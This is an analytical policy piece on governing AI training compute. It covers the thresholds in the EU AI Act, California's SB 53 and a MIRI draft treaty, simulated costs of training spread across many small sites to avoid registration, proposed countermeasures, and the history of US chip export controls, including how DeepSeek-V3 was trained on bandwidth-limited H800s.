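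The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. It would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. This registration threshold is about 1/6,300 of the American one, and a single server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips exceeds it.

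### What splitting the hardware changes

A duty attached to a model applies however the training hardware is divided. For example, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold whether the chips were in one building or fifty.

A rule that imposes duties on clusters must define where one cluster ends and the next begins. The draft American rule set a network speed threshold of 300 Gbit/s, so two halves of a cluster joined at 200 Gbit/s would have counted separately. In simulations, Streaming DiLoCo needs at most 5 Gbit/s, a sixtieth of that threshold, so developers could have used it to train across clusters that counted separately. Network speed was a sensible test when training needed fast links, but low-communication methods have made it the weakest part of such a definition.

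The draft treaty avoids this problem by treating chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 Gbit/s join them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The third test covers training spread across sites, whatever the link speed. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) notes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". An inspector who finds one small site, for example, may not be able to prove that it is part of a larger training run.

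Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires anyone to register a cluster, so splitting one does not exempt a developer from either law. Splitting only makes the training run harder to discover, since satellite images and electricity records can reveal a frontier-scale data centre but not a rack of servers. Few developers have much reason to hide a run today, because SB 53's penalties go up to $1 million and its main duties are to publish documents and report incidents. A ban like the treaty's would give them a much stronger motive.

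### A simulation of scattered training

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates what it would cost to exceed each threshold using only sites below the treaty's original limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman also works at MIRI. The study simulates training runs that nobody has carried out, extrapolating from published experiments. It assumes 100 Mbps internet connections and up to two years of training.

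The simulation first reduces the operations performed to the amount that a single well-connected cluster would have needed for the same training:

local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

The efficiency η is the product of up to four factors:

| Factor | Why compute is lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Local steps | replicas work from outdated weights between exchanges | about 90–98% |
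| Compression | the updates sent are slightly inaccurate | 99% |
| Number of replicas | averaging many different updates cancels part of each | 15–90% |
| Activations | rounding errors build up when a model spans several sites | 56% for a model in eight pieces, on cautious assumptions |

The last factor applies only when one replica is too large for a site. The first factor is 1 − α × log10(H), where H is the number of local steps and α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so using 50 local steps wastes about 9% of the compute.

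A second adjustment reflects how well the developer used the compute:

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

Small sites have little memory, which limits the size of the model they can train. A developer with many such sites therefore trains a small model on far too much text, when a larger model trained on less text would have reached the same quality with less computation. The factor χ measures this waste relative to the Chinchilla scaling laws.

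For 10^25 FLOP, the cheapest simulated arrangement has 34 sites, each with a replica of a 160-billion-parameter model. The chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Multiplying by an η of 0.37 gives 10^25, and multiplying that by a χ of 0.625 gives 6.4 × 10^24, so less than a quarter of the operations contribute to the model's quality.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Local-equivalent FLOP | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
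|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| SB 53, 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The costs cover chips, servers and networking but not electricity, buildings or staff.

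In the last row, a developer would spend $3.8 billion to get a model about as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a normal data centre, which is roughly what GPT-4 took by Epoch AI's estimate. If frontier runs now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, they are more than 200 times larger. The quality-adjusted figures don't support Rahman's conclusion that scattered training can produce models as capable as the current frontier.

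Legal thresholds count all the operations performed, including those wasted by scattering a run across many sites. The 625-site run would be well past SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, although its model would be only as good as one trained efficiently with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A scattered run therefore crosses a model threshold at a lower model quality than a centralised one. The threshold still applies in full, but the regulator does not know about the run.

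The evidence is strongest for the treaty's limit. Covenant-72B had reached half of 10^24 FLOP by March 2026, and the simulated run needs only two sites, so it loses little by being split up. However, Covenant's participants each had at least eight B200s and would all have had to register. Nobody has shown a run of that size on sites small enough to avoid registration.

### How much of this is due to compression

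Compression accounts for almost none of the simulated losses of compute. In the 34-site run, compressing updates 150-fold keeps 99% of the compute, and taking 19 local steps keeps about 94% if α is near 0.05. The run keeps 37% in total, so the replica factor must be about 40%, which means the use of many replicas removes about 60% of the compute.

The 1% loss is an assumption based on Covenant-72B, which nobody has also trained without compression for comparison. It is plausible for this run. In Sarfi and colleagues' small models, similarly compressed updates did slightly better than uncompressed DiLoCo with 15 local steps but clearly worse with 50. Even a 10% loss would change the cost by little more than a tenth.

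Without compression, though, the run would be impractical. At 32 bits per parameter, one update for the 160-billion-parameter model is 640 GB and takes 14 hours to send at 100 Mbps. Compressed 150-fold, it takes just under six minutes.

Rahman also reports the cheapest way to reach 10^25 local-equivalent FLOP at other connection speeds:

| Connection | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 16 | $12.9 million |
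| 300 Mbps | 23 | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

Bandwidth still matters. Cutting the speed a hundredfold raises the cost more than 200-fold, and most of the increase comes between 30 and 10 Mbps. At 10 Mbps, the cheapest option is to split each replica between two sites, which then have to exchange activations. Judging by their rated speed and the two-year limit, the chips would run at less than 0.5% of capacity, presumably because they would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. The 10^26 run at 100 Mbps has a milder form of the same problem. Its chips would reach about 3% of their rated speed, compared with 40% in the smaller runs, which explains why it costs almost nine times as much as the 625-site run for the same number of operations.

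When whole replicas fit on single sites, the table also roughly shows the effect of better or worse compression, because sending a third as much data has the same effect as tripling the connection speed. If developers could compress updates only 50-fold, a 100 Mbps line would serve them about as well as a 33 Mbps line does now, and the run would cost around $100 million. Compressing updates 450-fold at the same quality would lower the cost to about $19 million. A single cluster would cost about $10 million, so the cost can't fall much further, and compression already provides most of the savings it can on ordinary internet connections.

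### How far to trust the figures

The formulas behind the simulation come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. Rahman extrapolates them by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of replicas, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP. With cautious assumptions about activations, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by 49%. The scaling laws behind χ come from models trained with up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and errors in these laws could make scattered training look either better or worse than it is.

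As a check, Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives a penalty of about 2 for 34 replicas, while the simulation's η implies 2.7. The two agree fairly well, but both are based largely on the same DiLoCo experiments.

The two-year limit makes the costs look lower than they would be today. It comes from a formula for the longest sensible training run:

longest run = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware efficiency + growth of software efficiency + growth of spending)

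A run that lasts too long would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips, better methods and more money. At current growth rates, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months. That limit would reach two years only if something like the treaty had slowed the whole field, yet Rahman applies the two-year figure to the European and Californian thresholds too. Finishing the 10^25 run in four and a half months would take at least 5.4 times as many chips, at a cost of more than $165 million. According to the study, six months would be enough to pass the thresholds by wide margins, but this can't be true of the cheapest arrangements, because the 34-site run would have performed only about 7 × 10^24 operations by then.

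The simulation also appears to assume that each site receives a single combined update per exchange. It gives a site with the average American connection, 310 Mbps down and 57 Mbps up, almost the same number of local steps as one with 100 Mbps in both directions, which makes sense only if downloads are no larger than uploads. If each site downloaded every update separately, as Covenant-72B's participants did, each exchange in the 34-site run would require a site to download 33 updates of about 4 GB each, which would take three hours at 100 Mbps. The costs therefore depend on a central server to combine the updates, which nobody has yet shown to work at this level of compression.

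The supply of text is another constraint. The 10^26 run trains a 180-billion-parameter model on around 200 trillion tokens, 51 times the optimal amount of text. SmolLM3's developers used 11 trillion. Rahman concedes that the study's assumption that there is enough good text to train without repetition is generous.

Some assumptions err in the other direction. Training methods may improve, and developers often train a small model for longer than the scaling laws recommend because small models are cheaper to run. That could justify training on a few times the optimal amount of text, but hardly 51 times.

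### Rented chips

A developer could also split a run between accounts at several cloud companies. This is called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that the companies could catch this using data that they mostly already collect. The companies know who their customers are, and the paper assumes that fewer than ten of them can host frontier training.

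The proposed check has two stages. A cloud company first compares each job's total operations, operations per second and traffic between machines with set limits. If a job exceeds any of them, the company marks it as possible training. The limit on operations is deliberately low, for example 10^24 where the law's threshold is 10^26, so that the check catches parts of a larger run. The second stage adds up jobs by the same customer that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a certain amount of data. If the total is too high, an inspector reviews the jobs. A customer who adds irrelevant activity to a job still can't remove the arithmetic that training needs.

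Compression weakens the test for data exchange. Seferis and Fist would set the test's limit at the traffic of ordinary training "reduced by few orders of magnitude", and consider even a thousandfold reduction easy to see. In the earlier trillion-parameter example with 20 replicas, a limit a thousand times below ordinary traffic would be 20 TB per replica. With SparseLoCo, each replica would send about 9 TB and receive about 170 TB. The downloads would exceed the limit, but if a server combined the updates, traffic in both directions would stay under it. Lowering the limit to 2 TB would put the run well over it again but cause more false alarms, which Seferis and Fist accept because few customers run jobs this large.

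The method fails if separate jobs can train while exchanging almost no data, and it doesn't cover developers who own their chips. It also depends on cloud companies in different countries sharing information, which they only partly do. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

### Detection and shutdown

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips in several places. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the chips and nobody is in overall control.

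Large developers already train single models across several data centres for ordinary commercial reasons, mainly because one site can't get enough electricity. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5, and Google did it with Gemini 1.5. These runs have a known owner and use enormous buildings, so they pose little difficulty for a threshold on models. But a register of clusters has to count the buildings as one cluster, or it will understate what their owner can train.

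Decentralised training is harder to govern because there may be nobody to hold responsible. Some projects aim for networks in which participants find each other, check each other's work and replace members who leave. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous model would then have no single operator to order and no main site to disconnect. No project had built such a network by 2025, and all of them still relied on some central coordination. Even after a model's weights are published, a government could often shut down large-scale use, because running the model for many users takes a large amount of specialised hardware, usually in data centres that the government can find. It would lose this option if the training network also ran the finished model on its members' chips.

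Kryś and colleagues don't conclude that controls on compute have lost their value. Low-communication training lets people use chips in more places but doesn't reduce the number they need, and the largest companies can adopt any improvement that smaller groups discover. Better algorithms probably weaken fixed thresholds faster than low-communication training does. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two years, regardless of where the chips are.

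SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Training spread across many sites makes verification harder, which is a reason to combine the FLOP count with other evidence.

### Remedies

Rahman rates six countermeasures. The ratings are judgements, and the simulation supports only some of them:

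| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on public internet speed | high | low | extreme | no |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium | no |
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low | yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low | yes |
| Short-notice inspections | medium | medium | low | yes |
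| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | medium | medium | low | yes |

Slowing the public internet would work in principle, as the cost at 10 Mbps shows. But a government would have to cut everyone's connection to a small fraction of its current speed, and organisations with expensive hardware could easily pay for something faster. These problems don't apply to bandwidth caps inside data centres that inspectors already know about. Monitoring internet traffic is unpromising because most of it is encrypted and the simulated sites use less than 40 Mbps, which is within the range of an ordinary household.

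A chip registry records who owns each chip and when it changes hands. It works particularly well against scattered training, which is less efficient and needs extra chips to compensate. At 100 Mbps, the hardware for the 10^25 run costs about three times as much as a single cluster would, so more hardware has to be kept off the registry.

Location checks would strengthen a registry. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 km from the server. If many chips stopped replying at once, that would also be a warning. However, chips already in use can't perform the check without suitable firmware, and they will remain useful for years.

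Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. A scattered run needs people to install and maintain equipment at every site, and any of them might report it. If each of 300 workers independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Workers don't decide independently whether to report, and an employer might choose them for loyalty, but the chance that someone reports still rises with the number of sites. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. SB 53 already protects employees who report risks, but it covers only developers under California's jurisdiction. Programmes like these are unlikely to reach people who work for a foreign government.

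Short-notice inspections have a precedent in U.S. and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear sites. Evidence at one site may lead inspectors to the others. Because methods like Decoupled DiLoCo let training continue when a site drops out, Rahman recommends coordinated inspections of all suspected sites.

Financial investigators can help find the largest runs, because private spending of hundreds of millions of dollars on AI chips is hard to miss in a market economy. But the $1.6 million needed to break the treaty's limit is easy to miss, so the treaty would depend much more on the registry and on informants.

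The treaty first defined a cluster only by computing speed, so a site could stay below the limit and still have enough memory to train a large model. MIRI has since added a memory threshold, which also requires a site to register if it has more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simulation, this cuts the largest model that an unregistered site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer then needs about five times as many sites for the same quality, and the 10^25 run costs roughly 50% more. An earlier MIRI announcement said that the change nearly doubles the cost. The threshold adds nothing to the cost of the 10^24 run, whose two sites are already within the memory limit.

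A fivefold increase in the number of sites is probably worth more than the extra cost, because it gives registries, informants and inspectors more to find. But compression could weaken this remedy too. A limit of 91 billion parameters in 1,280 GB allows about 14 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer records. If training at lower precision halved that figure, an unregistered site could hold a model twice as large, and the treaty's administrators would have to lower the memory threshold to keep the same margin.

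## Export rules that cap chip bandwidth

Export controls let a government limit a chip's bandwidth before it ships, without inspecting the buyer. The United States capped the speed of chip-to-chip links in October 2022 and dropped the cap a year later. Its published rules now mainly limit how fast a chip can do arithmetic and, since January 2026, how fast it can read its own memory. Compressing gradients can't replace fast links inside a node, but compressing weights loosens a limit on memory bandwidth almost in proportion to the bits saved.

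### The 2022 ceiling

The ceiling came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. A seller needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions and every connection except those to working memory.
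- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800.

A chip that missed either condition could be exported without a licence. NVIDIA's A100 met both, with links of 600 GB/s and a product of 4,992. For Chinese customers, NVIDIA made the A800, which had the same arithmetic performance but links of 400 GB/s. It then made the H800, a version of the H100 with links slower than the original's 900 GB/s. The H800's product was about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but it still needed no licence.

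Because of the bandwidth ceiling, the H800's links ran at 400 GB/s, 2.25 times slower than the H100's. That was still about 400,000 times the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose for links between nodes.

### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the bandwidth ceiling in October 2023. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, cites public comments, new technology and a review of the first rule's effect. The rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), gives a more specific reason: some chips that the 2022 limits did not restrict could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips.

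The new test kept the arithmetic condition under the name total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A data-centre chip falls in the strictest class if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, however slow its links are. The H800 was far above that threshold and the A800 just above it. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls in this class if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The density test stops buyers from assembling the same computing power from many smaller chips.

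Multiplying by the number of bits makes the measure neutral between number formats. Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second when each has half as many bits, so the TPP stays the same:

| TPP | 16-bit operations per second | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 300 trillion | 600 trillion | 1,200 trillion |
| 21,000 | 1,312 trillion | 2,625 trillion | 5,250 trillion |

A developer who learns to train in 8 bits instead of 16 gets up to twice as much training from a chip with the same TPP, and 4-bit training could double that again on chips that support it. A TPP limit chosen when everyone trained in 16 bits is therefore looser today, and a regulator would have to halve it to restore its original effect. By contrast, SB 53's count of operations is the same at any precision.

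Compressing only the weights gives no advantage under these rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined an operation's length by its longest input or output, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit activation counts as a 16-bit operation, and it also runs at the chip's 16-bit speed. Small weights help only with memory, which neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rule limited.

### The H20 and the return of bandwidth

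NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, just below the 2023 limits. Its TPP was 15% of the H100's, but it had the same 900 GB/s links and could read its memory at 4 TB/s, faster than the H100's 3.35 TB/s. The H20 was therefore poor for training but very good for inference.

In April 2025 NVIDIA told investors that the US government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government worried that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. It imposed the requirement by letter, without adding a new ceiling to the published list. A few months later the government agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

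President Trump went further on 8 December 2025 and announced sales to China of NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s still need a licence, but the bureau now decides case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's article, lists the H200 at a TPP of 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s, and the MI325X at 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s.

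The January rule does not limit interconnect bandwidth, but the exporter must report it, and an American laboratory must test samples from every shipment against the reported figures. An H200 with 900 GB/s links, one and a half times the 2022 ceiling, can qualify.

Exports of a product to China also can't exceed half of what American customers have bought, measured by total TPP. A chip made only for China, like the A800, H800 or H20, has no American sales, so its quota would be zero. This removes much of the incentive to design chips just under a limit.

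### What applies in December 2026

The newest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. It covers chips in data centres anywhere that rent computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s by Introl's figure. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

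| Date | Links between chips | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 600 GB/s, together with the arithmetic test | 4,800 | no limit |
| October 2023 | no limit | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with high density | no limit |
| April 2025, by letter | the H20's level | – | the H20's level |
| January 2026, for case-by-case review | reported only | TPP below 21,000 | below 6,500 GB/s |
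| November 2026, for rented computing | no limit | combined TPP of 12 million | no limit |

The 2023 thresholds still determine which chips need a licence, and the January limits determine how the bureau reviews applications for China. Neither the bureau's summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's lists any change to those thresholds or limits. The published rules therefore do not cap chip-to-chip bandwidth, though the bureau can restrict particular chips by letter.

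The November rule also takes account of training across several sites. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that computers connected over long distances through the internet don't count as a supercomputer under its rules, which require a supercomputer to fit within 41,600 cubic feet. The new threshold applies to the combined chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources and work as a unified whole, including through digital links. Low-communication training makes it necessary to count linked sites together. It is less clear whether two sites that exchange one compressed update every 20 minutes are working as a unified whole.

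Model weights no longer have their own export classification. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created one, but the government never enforced that rule and has formally withdrawn it. A narrower restriction remains in the January 2026 conditions. Companies that rent out the licensed chips need the bureau's agreement to pass on weights trained on those chips to users not disclosed in the licence application.

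### How DeepSeek-V3 coped with slower links

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented case of a strong model trained on H800s, which NVIDIA had slowed down to fit the ceiling. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, counting only the active parameters. Pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, or 54 days, according to DeepSeek's technical report.

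Each H800 therefore averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second. Meta got around 400 trillion from each H100 when it trained Llama 3.1 405B with full-speed links. This comparison favors DeepSeek, because V3 did most of its multiplication in 8 bits, which can run twice as fast as the 16 bits Meta used. Even so, the H800 was good enough to train V3 with less than half the H100's link speed.

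V3's hardest problem was the traffic between experts. Each layer with experts has 256 of them to choose from, spread over eight nodes, and sends every token to eight. DeepSeek estimated that moving the tokens took about as long as computing with them, so without countermeasures the chips would have waited about half the time. Its engineers combined several methods:

| Measure | Effect on traffic | Kind |
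|---|---|---|
| Each token goes to experts on at most four nodes | up to half as many transfers between nodes | model design |
| No splitting within layers during training | avoids the heaviest use of links inside a node | division of work |
| Activations travel to the experts in 8 bits and return in 16 | a quarter less | 8-bit format |
| Most multiplication uses 8 bits | none, but faster arithmetic | 8-bit format |
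| Transfers for one batch run during computing for another | none, but less waiting | scheduling |
| 20 of each chip's 132 processing units handle only communication | none, but less waiting | scheduling |

Compression in the strict sense saved only that quarter. Scheduling saved more by overlapping nearly all the remaining transfer time with computation, but it used 15% of each chip's processing units. DeepSeek didn't compress its gradients, which it accumulated in 32 bits.

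Compressing weights and gradients would have made little difference. For each token, a layer sends 7,168 numbers to up to four nodes and receives 7,168 back from each, for a total of about 86 KB. With 58 such layers and a second exchange during the backward pass, a token can generate 10 MB of traffic between nodes. A training step had 63 million tokens and took about 20 seconds, so the total was up to 630 TB per step, or 15 GB/s from every chip. A 100 Mbps line carries less than a thousandth of that. Gradient traffic was much smaller, because the whole gradient is 2.7 TB at 32 bits and the cluster held only two copies of the experts, which contain nearly all the parameters.

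Inside each node, the tokens then traveled to the right chip over the NVLink connections, which the ceiling had slowed. This transfer had to finish at every one of those layers before the computation could continue. SparseLoCo and similar methods reduce only the traffic between replicas, so a buyer can't use them to make up for slow links inside a node.

The 2022 ceiling failed because it slowed the links between chips by only 2.25 times, which good engineering can make up for, especially when the chips' arithmetic speed is not reduced. A ceiling a hundred times lower would have been much harder to work around, but it would also have made the chips nearly useless for serving large models, since inference across several chips sends activations over the same links.

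### Smaller weights and memory bandwidth

To write one token, a chip has to read every weight that the token uses. For a single user this sets a maximum speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

V3's 37 billion active parameters take up 37 GB at 8 bits and 18.5 GB at 4 bits. The H20's bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s allows at most 108 tokens per second with 8-bit weights and 216 with 4-bit weights. A chip at the January limit of 6,500 GB/s could generate at most 176 tokens per second at 8 bits and 351 at 4 bits. To keep the maximum at 176 after users moved to 4-bit weights, a regulator would have to lower the limit to 3,250 GB/s, which would exclude the H200.

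A single H20 has 96 GB of memory, so V3 needs several. If each layer is split across eight chips, they can read the weights eight times as fast as one chip, but they have to combine their results within each layer, and slow links between them reduce the gain. This is a good technical reason for the 2025 letter to cover both memory bandwidth and the bandwidth between chips.

Large batches weaken the effect of compression. A chip that serves many users at once reads each weight once and uses it for all of them, so with enough users, arithmetic limits its speed instead of bandwidth. An H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A conventional model with 37 billion parameters needs 74 billion operations per token, so the chip can't exceed 4,000 tokens per second. It reaches that limit with about 37 users at 8 bits per weight, or 19 at 4 bits. Past that point, shrinking the weights further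 doesn't make it faster. An H100 can do nearly seven times as many operations per second, and reaches its limit only with about 300 users at 8 bits.

Mixture-of-experts models stay limited by memory bandwidth at higher numbers of simultaneous users, because different users' tokens need different experts. If V3's tokens were assigned to experts at random, 37 users would need about 70% of the experts in each layer. The chips would then read most of the 671 billion parameters at every step, so smaller weights would still help.

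Long contexts also reduce the benefit. For every new token, the chip has to read its stored record of the conversation, which, unlike the weights, can't be shared between users. V3 stores an unusually small record, about 70 KB per token of context, so 128,000 tokens take 9 GB. At that length, the H20's maximum falls to 87 tokens per second with 8-bit weights and 145 with 4-bit weights, so halving the weights makes it 1.7 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Models with larger records gain less, unless their developers compress the record too.

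The formula limits passes through the model rather than tokens, and one pass can yield more than one token. V3 can predict an extra token and check it on the next pass. DeepSeek reports that this makes V3 1.8 times as fast, which is nearly the speedup from halving the size of the weights.

### What fits on one chip

Compression often determines whether a model can run on a given chip. A model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 18 GB at 4.5 bits. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, can hold only the smaller version. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on one such card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The practical lag is probably longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to the benchmarks than large ones.

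OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, from the same month, has 117 billion parameters. With its expert weights stored at 4.25 bits each, it fits on one 80 GB data-centre chip, a size NVIDIA has sold since 2020. OpenAI reported that the model nearly matched o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had released four months earlier. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 GB of memory. Consumer cards with that much memory can fall under an exemption in the 2023 rule, which covers chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres.

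The strongest open models of 2026 are too big to fit on a single H200. Fitting Kimi K3 into the chip's 141 GB would take 0.4 bits per weight, far below any level at which a model this good has been shown to work. A machine with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, which is too little for Moonshot's 1.56 TB file but enough for the volunteers' 2.5-bit version, at about 875 GB. If the compressed model keeps its quality, better compression could cut the number of machines a buyer with licensed H200s needs from two to one, for a model close to the frontier of mid-2026.

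### Whether the gap stays the same

Developers who aren't subject to the export rules can compress their models too. NVIDIA's B200 reads memory at 8 TB/s, twice as fast as an H20. The single-user formula gives it a maximum of 216 tokens per second on V3 with 8-bit weights and 432 with 4-bit weights. The H20's maximum rises from 108 to 216, which is half the B200's at either precision.

The gap may even widen, because the B200 can multiply 4-bit numbers directly, at twice its 8-bit speed. The H20, H100 and H200 have to unpack 4-bit weights first, so they save memory and bandwidth but not arithmetic time. The B200's TPP of about 36,000 is also well above the January limit. On the other hand, restricted developers have a stronger reason to look for savings, although DeepSeek published its methods and its American competitors could adopt them.

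How reassuring this is depends on the purpose of the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the January 2026 rule by the need to maintain American technological superiority, and a constant ratio serves that aim. The 2022 rule cited specific dangers, including weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. A model good enough for one of those tasks is dangerous even if someone else has a better one, and compression makes it possible to reach that level with slower chips.
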